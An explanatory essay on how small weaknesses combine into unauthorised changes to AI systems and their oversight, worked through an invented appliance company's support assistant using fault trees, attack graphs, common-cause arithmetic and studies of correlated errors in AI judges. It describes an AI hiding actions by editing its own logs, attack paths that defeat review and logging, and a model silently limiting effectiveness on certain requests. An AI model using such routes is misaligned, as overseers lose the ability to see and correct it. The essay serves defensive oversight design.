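# How small weaknesses combine into unauthorised changes to AI systems and their oversight

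## Oversight channels and the parts of an AI system that can be changed

An organisation that runs an AI system supervises it through oversight channels, which are the means by which people see what the system does or can correct it. They include logs, automated monitors, approval steps, tests, and controls for updating the system, restoring an earlier version or switching it off. Most oversight channels are ordinary software with their own passwords and settings, and they have ordinary weaknesses, such as an account that nobody closed or a permission wider than the job needs. A weakness is any flaw, misconfiguration or excess permission that makes an unwanted action easier. A single weakness may do no harm for years, but several can form a chain in which each step makes the next one possible or hides it. Through such a chain, an intruder, a careless employee or the AI system itself can change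 how the system behaves, or what its supervisors see, without permission and sometimes without anyone noticing. A compound failure is one that several weaknesses cause together and none would cause alone.

### What surrounds the model

A deployed AI system includes both the model and the code around it, which fetches documents, calls other programs and passes answers along. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, says most real-world failures start in this "glue code". The guide gives no counts, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's judgement.

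Who may change a part of an AI system depends first on who runs that part. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure; and end-users. One firm can be both developer and operator. The table uses these terms and describes the usual arrangement, though individual companies differ.

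| Part | What it does | Who can normally change it | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The billions of learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour | The developer; also an operator that hosts its own copy | Anyone who re-runs the tests, or who checks the file against a code that the developer computed from the original |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words | The operator's product staff | Readers of the change log; users, if replies turn odd |
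| Tool permissions | Determine which files, accounts and outside programs the model can act on | The operator's administrators | Owners of those other systems, when unfamiliar actions turn up |
| Safety classifiers and their thresholds | Smaller models that score requests and replies; the threshold is the score at which they block | The developer or cloud provider, and customers within limits | Users, if the filter blocks more; few people, if it blocks less |
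| Routing between models | Rules that decide which model answers a request | The developer or operator | Users, if the interface labels each answer |
| Logs | Records of what people and programs did | Administrators of the logging service | An investigator who looks for an entry and finds a gap |
| Monitors | Programs, some of them AI models, that check activity and raise alarms | Security or safety staff | Often nobody, since a disabled monitor and a quiet day look alike |
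| Evaluation scorers | Programs that mark a model's answers in a test | The team that runs the tests | Someone who reads the answers as well as the marks |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | Release engineers | Whoever next tries to use it |
| Shutdown | Stops the system | Operations staff | Whoever next tries to use it |

Most of these parts depend on configuration settings, which are separately stored values or texts that control how the system runs. Examples include permissions, thresholds and system prompts. A person with the right access can edit a setting in seconds, whereas changing weights requires training or a replacement file.

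Several parties can hold the right to change the same part of an AI system. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a manual for the older version of its Foundry platform, describes filters that sort violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content into four severity levels and by default block the upper two. Every customer can raise that threshold so that the filters block only the highest level, but turning them off altogether needs Microsoft's approval. A customer's program can also select another existing filter configuration for a single text request, and that configuration overrides the one attached to the deployment. An administrator who checks only the deployment's setting therefore cannot tell which filter a given request went through. Microsoft also monitors the service for breaches of its terms, separately from the filters.

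Routing shows how much the last column of the table depends on design. On Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, some flagged requests go to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead. Business customers who connect their own programs to the model get no automatic switching until they configure it.

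Anthropic disclosed less with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Its published documentation stated that the model would, without notifying the user, limit its effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model. Anthropic had authorised the arrangement, so this was no breach, but it bears on who would notice an unauthorised change. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether the stronger or a weaker model had answered them. If professional testers struggle to detect a documented switch, ordinary users are a poor safeguard against an unannounced one. A record made at the time works better.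 The software described in *Fallbacks*, a manual page from the UK's AI Security Institute, stores which model produced each answer in a test.

### Credentials, roles, boundaries and logs

A credential is something a person or program uses to prove its identity to a computer, such as a password, a key file, or the long string of characters that one program sends to another. The computer checks only the credential, so it treats anyone who has a copy as the owner.

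A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "release manager", which an administrator assigns to people or programs. IDPro, a professional body for identity management, defines access as the permissions and privileges of users, system processes and other entities. An automated job can therefore have as much access as a senior engineer. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program has only the access its task requires. ETSI requires a version of this rule for the permissions an AI system has on other systems.

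A privilege boundary is a line in a system beyond which people and programs have more rights. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses these boundaries to divide a generic overseen system into five levels, from lowest to highest: outside advisers, who have no rights within the system, users, the AI system, the oversight staff, and their superiors. The paper extends the usual definition to cover intervention, so that people and programs on the higher side of a boundary can also correct those on the lower side. The boundary between the AI system and its overseers matters most here. Ditz and colleagues point out that if the AI system gained rights similar to its overseers', it could overwrite their interventions.

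A log is a running record of who did what, and when. It is useful only if the people whose actions it records cannot rewrite it. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of security controls that privileged users who are the subject of an audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. It also lists the log's settings among the things to protect. Someone who can change those settings can stop the system from writing an entry, which leaves an investigator in the same position as if the entry had been deleted. If twenty programs share a credential, the log still records each action, but an investigator cannot tell from it which program was responsible.

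### Three outcomes

Unauthorised changes can have three different results, and a single incident may produce more than one of them.

Someone can change how an AI system behaves by adding a line to its system prompt, widening a tool permission or swapping its weights. If the oversight channels still work, people have a fair chance of seeing the effects.

Oversight of an AI system can change while the system itself stays the same. For example, someone might raise the score at which a monitor sounds an alarm, or loosen the scorer that decides whether a new version passes its tests. Such a change causes no immediate harm, but it leaves people less able to notice or respond to later problems.

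The record of a change may also be lost, so that nobody can establish who made it, when, or whether anyone made it at all. This does no direct harm to users, but it makes the system harder to repair. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", and without a trustworthy record an operator has to guess which earlier version was good.

Ditz and colleagues use a standard checklist that separates similar threats. Tampering covers malicious modification of the AI or its overseers' tools, while repudiation covers forbidden operations by someone who exploits poor tracking. The checklist assumes an attacker, but these outcomes can also result from haste or a mistake.

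The European standards body ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and to tell users before updating a model, but it only recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration. A separate clause requires developers to keep an audit trail of how they manage models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime. A developer with no such records would therefore not comply, though one with only a loose history of its prompts might.

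### What a human overseer needs

Oversight channels serve people, and the people have to be in a position to use them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and which intervention would help.
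- Causal power: the person can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which someone exhausted cannot reliably do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

Sterz and colleagues argue on conceptual grounds that a person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the person is able to take that action, they know that the risk is imminent and what to do about it, and they want to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, presents considerations that fit these conditions and adds guidance for people who build oversight interfaces. Sterz and colleagues concede that oversight can be more or less effective and that what counts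 as "sufficient" knowledge or power depends on the setting. A company can therefore use their conditions to decide what to look for, but not to determine how much logging or how many stop controls it needs.

Ditz and colleagues apply threat modelling to human oversight, analysing it as if it were an IT application under attack. They show how technical weaknesses undermine the first two conditions, epistemic access and causal power. Overseers lose epistemic access if the AI system has permission to write to its own log files, because it can then hide a forbidden operation even from someone who reads every line. Overseers who work remotely lose causal power if the network link to the AI system fails or someone cuts it, because their command to stop never arrives. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option, because the person can press the button but it has no effect.

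Ditz and colleagues identify a technical way for an overseer to lose self-control, which, like fitting intentions, seems to be a matter of personnel. They class it as a loss of self-control when an intruder logs in with the overseer's stolen password and the system records the intruder's actions as the overseer's. This stretches the original definition, because the overseer can still decide and act freely, even though the name in the log no longer matches the person who acted.

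### An invented company with four minor weaknesses

Brackwell is an invented company that sells kitchen appliances. Its support assistant answers customers' questions and grants refunds. Brackwell rents the model from a developer and cannot change the weights. It controls the rest through a settings service, a program that stores the system prompt, the refund limit and the thresholds and sends them to the running assistant. A classifier scores each refund reply for risk, and replies that score above one of these thresholds go to a human reviewer before the customer sees them.

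The company has four weaknesses, each with an innocent history.

- E1: many build jobs, the automated tasks that assemble and test new versions of the software, share one credential. Issuing one to each job seemed like needless work. A few of the jobs have to write settings, so the shared credential carries the release role.
- E2: an administrator left two years ago and the account still works, with the same role. Brackwell never adopted what IDPro calls access certification, the ongoing review of who has which access.
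- A: the settings service needs only one approver for a change, and the approver can be the person who proposed it. Engineers wanted to fix urgent problems at night.
- L: the release role can also edit the change log, because someone once asked to correct typing errors in it.

RAND lists shared credentials, overly broad permissions and missing audit trails among the common ways AI systems fail.

Suppose an unauthorised person obtains the build credential, which gives them the release role. The settings service requires only one approver, so they approve their own change and raise the threshold until hardly any refund reply reaches a reviewer. If the service required a second approver from another team, the change would wait in a queue until that approver rejected it. The change adds an entry to the change log, which Brackwell's operations manager reads every Monday. The manager would find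 the entry within a week, but the release role can also edit the log, and the intruder deletes the entry.

The outsider could have used the forgotten account just as well for the first step. E1 and E2 are alternatives, so even if Brackwell gave every build job its own credential, the outsider could still get in through that account. No other weakness here can replace A or L. Requiring a second approver would stop the new threshold from taking effect. A log that the release role cannot edit would not stop it, but the manager would see the change on Monday. A and L are no use to an outsider who has no way in, and without A, a request made with the build credential would be rejected.

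The same sequence can happen without an intruder. An engineer might raise a test's threshold through a build job and forget to restore it, and a colleague tidying the change log might delete the entry as clutter. Either way, the reviewers find fewer refunds in their queue, as they would if the assistant had improved.

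## Theory of how small weaknesses combine

At Brackwell, the shared credential gave the intruder access, the one-approver rule let the change through, and the editable log hid it. Weaknesses can combine in at least four ways, and a repair for one of these ways may do nothing about the others.

### Four ways of combining

An intruder may use one weakness to get the access needed to exploit the next, as with Brackwell's build credential and the one-approver rule. A company can stop such a sequence by blocking any step for which the intruder has no alternative.

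Several safeguards may also depend on the same thing and fail together when it fails, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose Brackwell adds a second safeguard alongside human review, a monitor that counts refunds every hour and sounds an alarm above a set number. If the monitor reads its alarm level from the settings service that also stores the review threshold, anyone who controls that service can disable both the monitor and human review. The shared element could also be a password, a supplier or an AI model, and it may lie outside the company, as when several AI developers use the same testing contractor.

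One weakness can also hide the effect of another. Brackwell's editable change log did nothing to raise the refund threshold, but it meant the wrong threshold could stay in force for months. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, an essay without new data, that the AI failures people most often overlook weaken the human and institutional checks that would have caught them.

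Finally, separate harmless changes can accumulate until a protection no longer holds. Suppose Brackwell's product team exempts refunds under £20 from review in January because so little money is at stake. In May an engineer raises the threshold slightly to shorten the queue, and in September the finance staff double the refund limit for the holiday season. The right person approves each change, but nobody approves the combination, and by October the assistant can grant larger refunds with less review than anyone intended. A reviewer who compares each new setting only with the previous one will miss the problem, but would see it by comparing the current settings with January's. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar build-up of risk in AI systems with memory, across conversations, memory updates and rounds of retraining.

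### Three theories of accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He identified two properties that together make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means components can affect one another outside the normal sequence of work, whether or not the designers intended it. Tight coupling means there is no slack between components, so what happens in one directly affects the other. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes both definitions from the book. PSNet's 2019 summary of *Normal Accidents*, on a US health agency's patient-safety site, explains that in a complex system no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do.

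Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, failures that are trivial in themselves and each have a backup will sooner or later interact to cause an accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the character of the system, not because they are frequent.

Brackwell has both properties to a mild degree. The release role's permission to correct typing errors in the log affects whether anyone notices a change to the refund threshold, though whoever granted it was not thinking about refunds. The coupling is tight because a new threshold takes effect immediately. Delaying each change by a day would loosen the coupling but would also slow repairs at night.

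Perrow's theory also gives a reason to be wary of adding safeguards. O'Reilly's *Complexity, Control and Sociological Models* explains that hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so that one component's failure does not lead directly to disaster. But each layer also makes the system more complex. According to Princeton University Press' description of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow thought that typical precautions may help create new categories of accident, and at Chernobyl tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Brackwell's hourly refund monitor, for example, would need its own account, permissions and settings, each of which could be another weakness.

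The British psychologist James Reason devised the best-known picture of layered defences, the Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) summarises the model by describing each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are slips and violations by people directly at work, from latent conditions, such as Brackwell's forgotten account, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers.

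The Swiss cheese model does not by itself explain why the weaknesses in different safeguards would line up. Adding a safeguard makes an accident much less likely if the weaknesses occur at random, but adding another of the same kind does not help if one cause creates a weakness in all of them.

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident happens because the people or programs controlling a process did not keep it within safe limits, which can happen even when no component breaks. Kasneci and Kasneci describe accidents in this approach as the result of interactions among technical, human and organisational elements. A controller must be able to act on the process and must receive accurate information about it. These needs resemble causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective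 human overseer.

Leveson's approach fits Brackwell well because every component worked as specified. The settings service accepted a valid number from an account with the right role, and the classifier compared each score with that number. Even so, the reviewers no longer saw the risky refunds, and Leveson's approach treats that loss of control as the accident.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that chains of weaknesses are a product of hindsight. An investigator who knows how an incident ended can work backwards and pick out the few events that led there, which makes the path look direct. Before the incident, an engineer faces far more possible combinations than anyone could examine. The investigator also has to decide where to stop, and it is tempting to stop at the last person who touched the system. *When Accidents Are Normal* contrasts this habit of looking for the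 last link with Perrow's question of how normal operations could combine into a catastrophe at all.

Leveson's answer is to stop using chains of events as the basic form of explanation, and STPA, the procedure built on her theory, starts with the controls a system needs. A more modest answer is to keep the chain but test it as a hypothesis. An investigator can repair one weakness in a copy of the system, repeat the events, and see whether the outcome changes. By this test, Brackwell's one-approver rule was a real cause, not just something that looks bad in hindsight. The test cannot show that the chain was the only possible one, because a history of the incident would not include the forgotten account.

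Another objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. It studies organisations that run complex and dangerous systems with few catastrophes, including air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations. If they can do this, accidents in such systems are not inevitable. Perrow's answer for air traffic control was that better organisation and technical changes had made it less dangerous by reducing the complexity and tight coupling he had warned about.

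That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a complex organisation has no accident, a defender of Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet, or that the organisation was less complex than it looked. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* makes the related point that the two properties cannot produce an accident on their own. They indicate which systems are vulnerable, but not what will go wrong or when. *Beyond Normal Accidents* finds limitations in both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research, and proposes a systems approach instead. Many of its examples come from aerospace, notably the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

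High-reliability research shows that good management can do a great deal to prevent accidents, though its findings may apply only partly to AI oversight. Staff at a company that changes its models and settings every few weeks have less time to learn how their system behaves than the crew of an aircraft carrier has.

The most damaging objection to layered defences is that the layers are not independent. Unlike the others, it lends itself to calculation and experiment.

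### The effect of a shared cause

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody states how much each layer helps. By its arithmetic, if the layers fail independently, the probability that all of them miss an attack is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. Three safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 10 would then all miss the same attack 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

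Dung and Mai compare two extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, so nine of them add no protection.

The beta-factor model, which engineers use for common-cause failures, covers the cases in between. It assigns a fraction of each safeguard's failures, β (beta), to a shared cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. With n safeguards that each fail with probability p, the probability that all fail together is approximately

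βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, so β is 0.1. For three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10, the shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and independent failures contribute 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000729. The probability that all three fail together is therefore about 0.0107, almost all of it from the shared cause. This is nearly eleven times the 0.001 for fully independent safeguards.

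The same formula gives these probabilities of joint failure for other numbers of safeguards and other values of β, if each safeguard still fails 1 time in 10:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| One twentieth | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| One tenth | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| One half | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

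If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a fourth safeguard lowers the risk from 1.07% to 1.01%. Keeping three safeguards and halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.59%. Brackwell would therefore gain more by moving its refund monitor off the shared settings service than by adding another monitor that depends on that service.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only two of three safeguards, and β is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where a system must be extremely reliable. They also think the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak. But at lower levels of reliability, researchers can count how often safeguards fail together, and several have done so.

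### Tests of independence

The classic experiment concerned ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer, because different people are expected to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

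Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One pair of programs from different universities shared 325 failures, when their individual failure rates would predict about two if they failed independently.

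As far as the researchers could tell, the students had not copied from each other, but they had trouble with the same parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They cautioned that their result covered a single small problem and did not show N-version programming to be useless, only less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misstating what the experiment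 had done.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs computed the wrong kind of circle around three points, a mistake that appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' tools.

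Majority voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the benefit probably came from outvoting it. Voting works well when one program is wrong, but it does little against a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

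Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, comprising 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to companies that use similar AI models to write, defend and test software, and concludes that some defects will be of a kind that no stage is well placed to detect.

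Developers often oversee AI by using one language model to check the work of another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

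If an AI judge has no answer key and makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, sometimes by more when the judge and the model came from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the problem with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance:

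similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models, without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another company 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, though, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

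Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. Their study and Kim and colleagues' study both used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and both relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are a different task from monitoring an AI system's actions.

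*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a test closer to that work, with more recent models. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to carry out, and recorded which ones each of several checks let through. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a shared cause behind nearly half of each judge's failures, far more than the tenth in the worked example. A filter of fixed rules combined with one of the judges did much better, with 1.3% of the actions getting past both, about what would be expected if their failures were independent.

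Some actions may be harder for any judge to assess, and Yang could not separate this from a flaw that the judges share. The overlap matters more to the operator than its cause. A more serious limitation is that nobody was trying to get past the checks. Someone who studied a particular combination of rules and judges might find actions that both would miss, so the low figure for the mixed pair may not hold against a deliberate attempt.

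Dung and Mai asked the same question about alignment techniques, which developers use to try to make a model behave as intended. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a model learning early in training to feign good behaviour, or tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. Three relatively cheap techniques shared almost all of these failure conditions: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. But they judged that two others might each work under most of the conditions where the other fails: debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly.

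Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than measurement, and they call them exploratory. Their advice to researchers nevertheless agrees with the beta-factor calculation. A technique that fails fairly often, but on different occasions from the techniques already in use, can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails on the same occasions as those techniques.

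## Methods for mapping combined failures

The beta factor gives engineers a reason to worry about shared causes, but it does not identify which combinations of failures threaten a particular system. Safety engineers and security testers look for these by mapping how failures could combine. They can work backwards from the disaster, forwards from an intruder's first foothold, or outwards from the controls meant to prevent harm. Where they start affects which combinations they find.

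### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways an unwanted event could happen. The analyst writes that event, called the top event, at the top of the page and its causes on the line below, joined to it by a gate. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way and stops at basic events, which are simple enough to estimate or repair directly.

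For Brackwell, suppose the top event is that an outsider changes the review threshold and nobody notices. Three things must happen, so they sit under an AND gate: the outsider gets the release role, the outsider's change takes effect, and the log entry disappears before the manager reads the log on Monday. The first has an OR gate beneath it, because either the build credential (E1) or the forgotten account (E2) will do. The other two are basic events that depend on the one-approver rule (A) and the editable log (L). In symbols:

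top event = (E1 OR E2) AND A AND L

A cut set is any group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if every member is necessary. Multiplying out the expression gives Brackwell's two minimal cut sets, {E1, A, L} and {E2, A, L}. All four weaknesses together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the outsider needs only one way in, either E1 or E2.

The minimal cut sets are informative even without probability estimates. Both have at least three members, so this is a compound failure. A and L appear in both sets, so completely repairing either one blocks every route in the tree.

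An attack tree uses the same gates but has an attacker's goal at the top. Components fail by chance, but an attacker chooses a route, so analysts often label the branches with the effort required instead of probabilities. At an OR gate the attacker takes the easier branch, and at an AND gate the efforts are added because the attacker must complete every branch. Suppose an outsider needs 10 hours to obtain the build credential, 30 to obtain the forgotten account, and an hour for each of the other two steps. The quickest attack then takes 12 hours. Giving each build job its own credential would raise that to 32 hours, because the outsider could still use the forgotten account.

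An ordinary AND gate does not record the order of events, but the outsider can delete the log entry only after the change has created it. Everything in a tree also depends on its top event. If Brackwell's analyst had left out "and nobody notices", L would have dropped out of the tree and the log would have seemed irrelevant.

### Brackwell's risk in numbers

The following probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the events are independent. Over a year, an outsider has a 0.10 probability of obtaining the build credential and a 0.05 probability of getting into the forgotten account. An outsider who has the release role has a 0.5 probability of putting a change into effect and a 0.4 probability of removing the log entry in time.

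For an OR gate, the analyst works out the probability that neither event happens and subtracts it from one. The probability that the outsider gets in is therefore 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.145 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.029, or 2.9% a year. The table repeats the calculation for several repairs. Its last column leaves out L, so it covers every unauthorised change to the threshold, whether or not anyone notices.

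| Repair | Unnoticed change | Any unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 7.25% |
| Close the forgotten account (E2 falls to 0) | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Give each build job its own credential (E1 falls to 0) | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Require a second approver (A falls to 0.05) | 0.29% | 0.725% |
| Stop the release role from editing the log (L falls to 0) | 0% | 7.25% |

Removing the shared build credential completely leaves more than three times as much risk as adding a second approver, even though adding the approver leaves the credential in place. The credential looks like the worst of the four weaknesses because it is the likelier way in and gives a stranger a powerful role. But the worst single weakness may not be the best one to fix, because an attacker may have another way in. Protecting the log removes the risk of an unnoticed change but does not prevent changes, so Brackwell has good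 reason to both protect the log and add the approver.

The probabilities are guesses, because Brackwell has no record of break-ins from which to calculate them. However, the analyst can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. L does not affect the choice between a second approver and separate credentials, because it multiplies both results equally. The approver is the better repair as long as it lowers A below about 0.17, which even a fairly careless approver might achieve. The choice is more sensitive to E2, the probability that an outsider gets into the forgotten account. If E2 were below about 1.1%, the build credential would be almost the only way in, and removing it would be the better repair.

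The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A and L both depend on the release role, and an outsider skilled enough to delete the log entry can probably also approve a change. If that were always so, both steps would succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the total would double to 5.8%. Estimating each weakness separately, however carefully, would not reveal this dependence.

Brackwell's calculation is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which began in the nuclear and aerospace industries. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the classical version assumes that analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. This assumption suits language models poorly because their decision logic is opaque and they can fail in ways that hide their errors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a modified procedure in which assessors sample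 possible hazards, trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards, and record their reasoning and uncertainty. They report risk in bands rather than as a single figure.

Bands show uncertainty that point estimates leave out, but they widen quickly along a chain. If each of Brackwell's three factors (0.145, 0.5 and 0.4) could be half or double its stated value, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.4% to 23%. That range is too wide to be much help in deciding whether the assistant is safe enough to run. The uncertainty matters less when comparing two repairs, because errors in the factors they share cancel out.

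### Severity scores for single flaws

Security teams often decide what to repair first by ranking flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit organisation FIRST. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes "base scores", which reflect the innate characteristics of a single flaw, for almost all known vulnerabilities. It does not supply environmental scores, which reflect a flaw's effect on a particular organisation. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 explains how an organisation can adjust a score to its own need for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the adjusted score still describes a single flaw.

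Scores for single flaws understate the severity of a chain because the later steps look hard to reach. Only someone with the release role can edit Brackwell's log, and the CVSS version 3.1 formula gives a flaw a lower score if an attacker needs high privileges to exploit it. L would score about 2.7 (low) if its effect on data integrity is minor, and A about 4.9 (medium) if its effect is serious. A flaw with the same serious effect that anyone could exploit from outside would score 7.5 (high). A company that repaired only flaws scoring 7 or more would therefore leave A and L unrepaired, even though the build credential supplies the privileges that both require. In practice, neither would have a public score, because they result from Brackwell's own choices and are not flaws in a published product.

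FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lets analysts score several flaws as one attack, which it calls vulnerability chaining. The combined score reflects how easy the first flaw is to exploit and how much damage the last makes possible, and the analyst should list the separate flaws and their scores alongside it. This is guidance and not a formal part of the scoring system. Analysts have to work out for themselves which flaws connect, so the method measures the severity of known chains but does not help find new ones.

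### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a way of discovering them. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define it as a compact representation of every path through a system that ends with an intruder achieving a goal. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can take it, and results, which may satisfy the preconditions of later steps. Brackwell's graph has four steps:

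| Step | Preconditions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Use the build credential | The outsider has a copy | The outsider has the release role |
| Use the forgotten account | The account still works and the outsider can log in | The outsider has the release role |
| Approve one's own change | The outsider has the release role, and one approver is enough | The new threshold is in force, and the log contains an entry |
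| Edit the log | The outsider has the release role, the role can edit the log, and the log contains an entry | The entry is gone |

A program can build the graph by starting with the facts that are initially true, applying every step whose preconditions hold, adding the results to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Unlike the fault tree, the graph records that the change must come before the deletion. It can also reveal goals the analyst had not considered. The settings service stores the system prompt and the refund limit as well as the threshold, so if the program has rules for those settings, it will find that the release role gives access to them too. An analyst drawing a fault tree for the threshold would have no reason to include those other settings.

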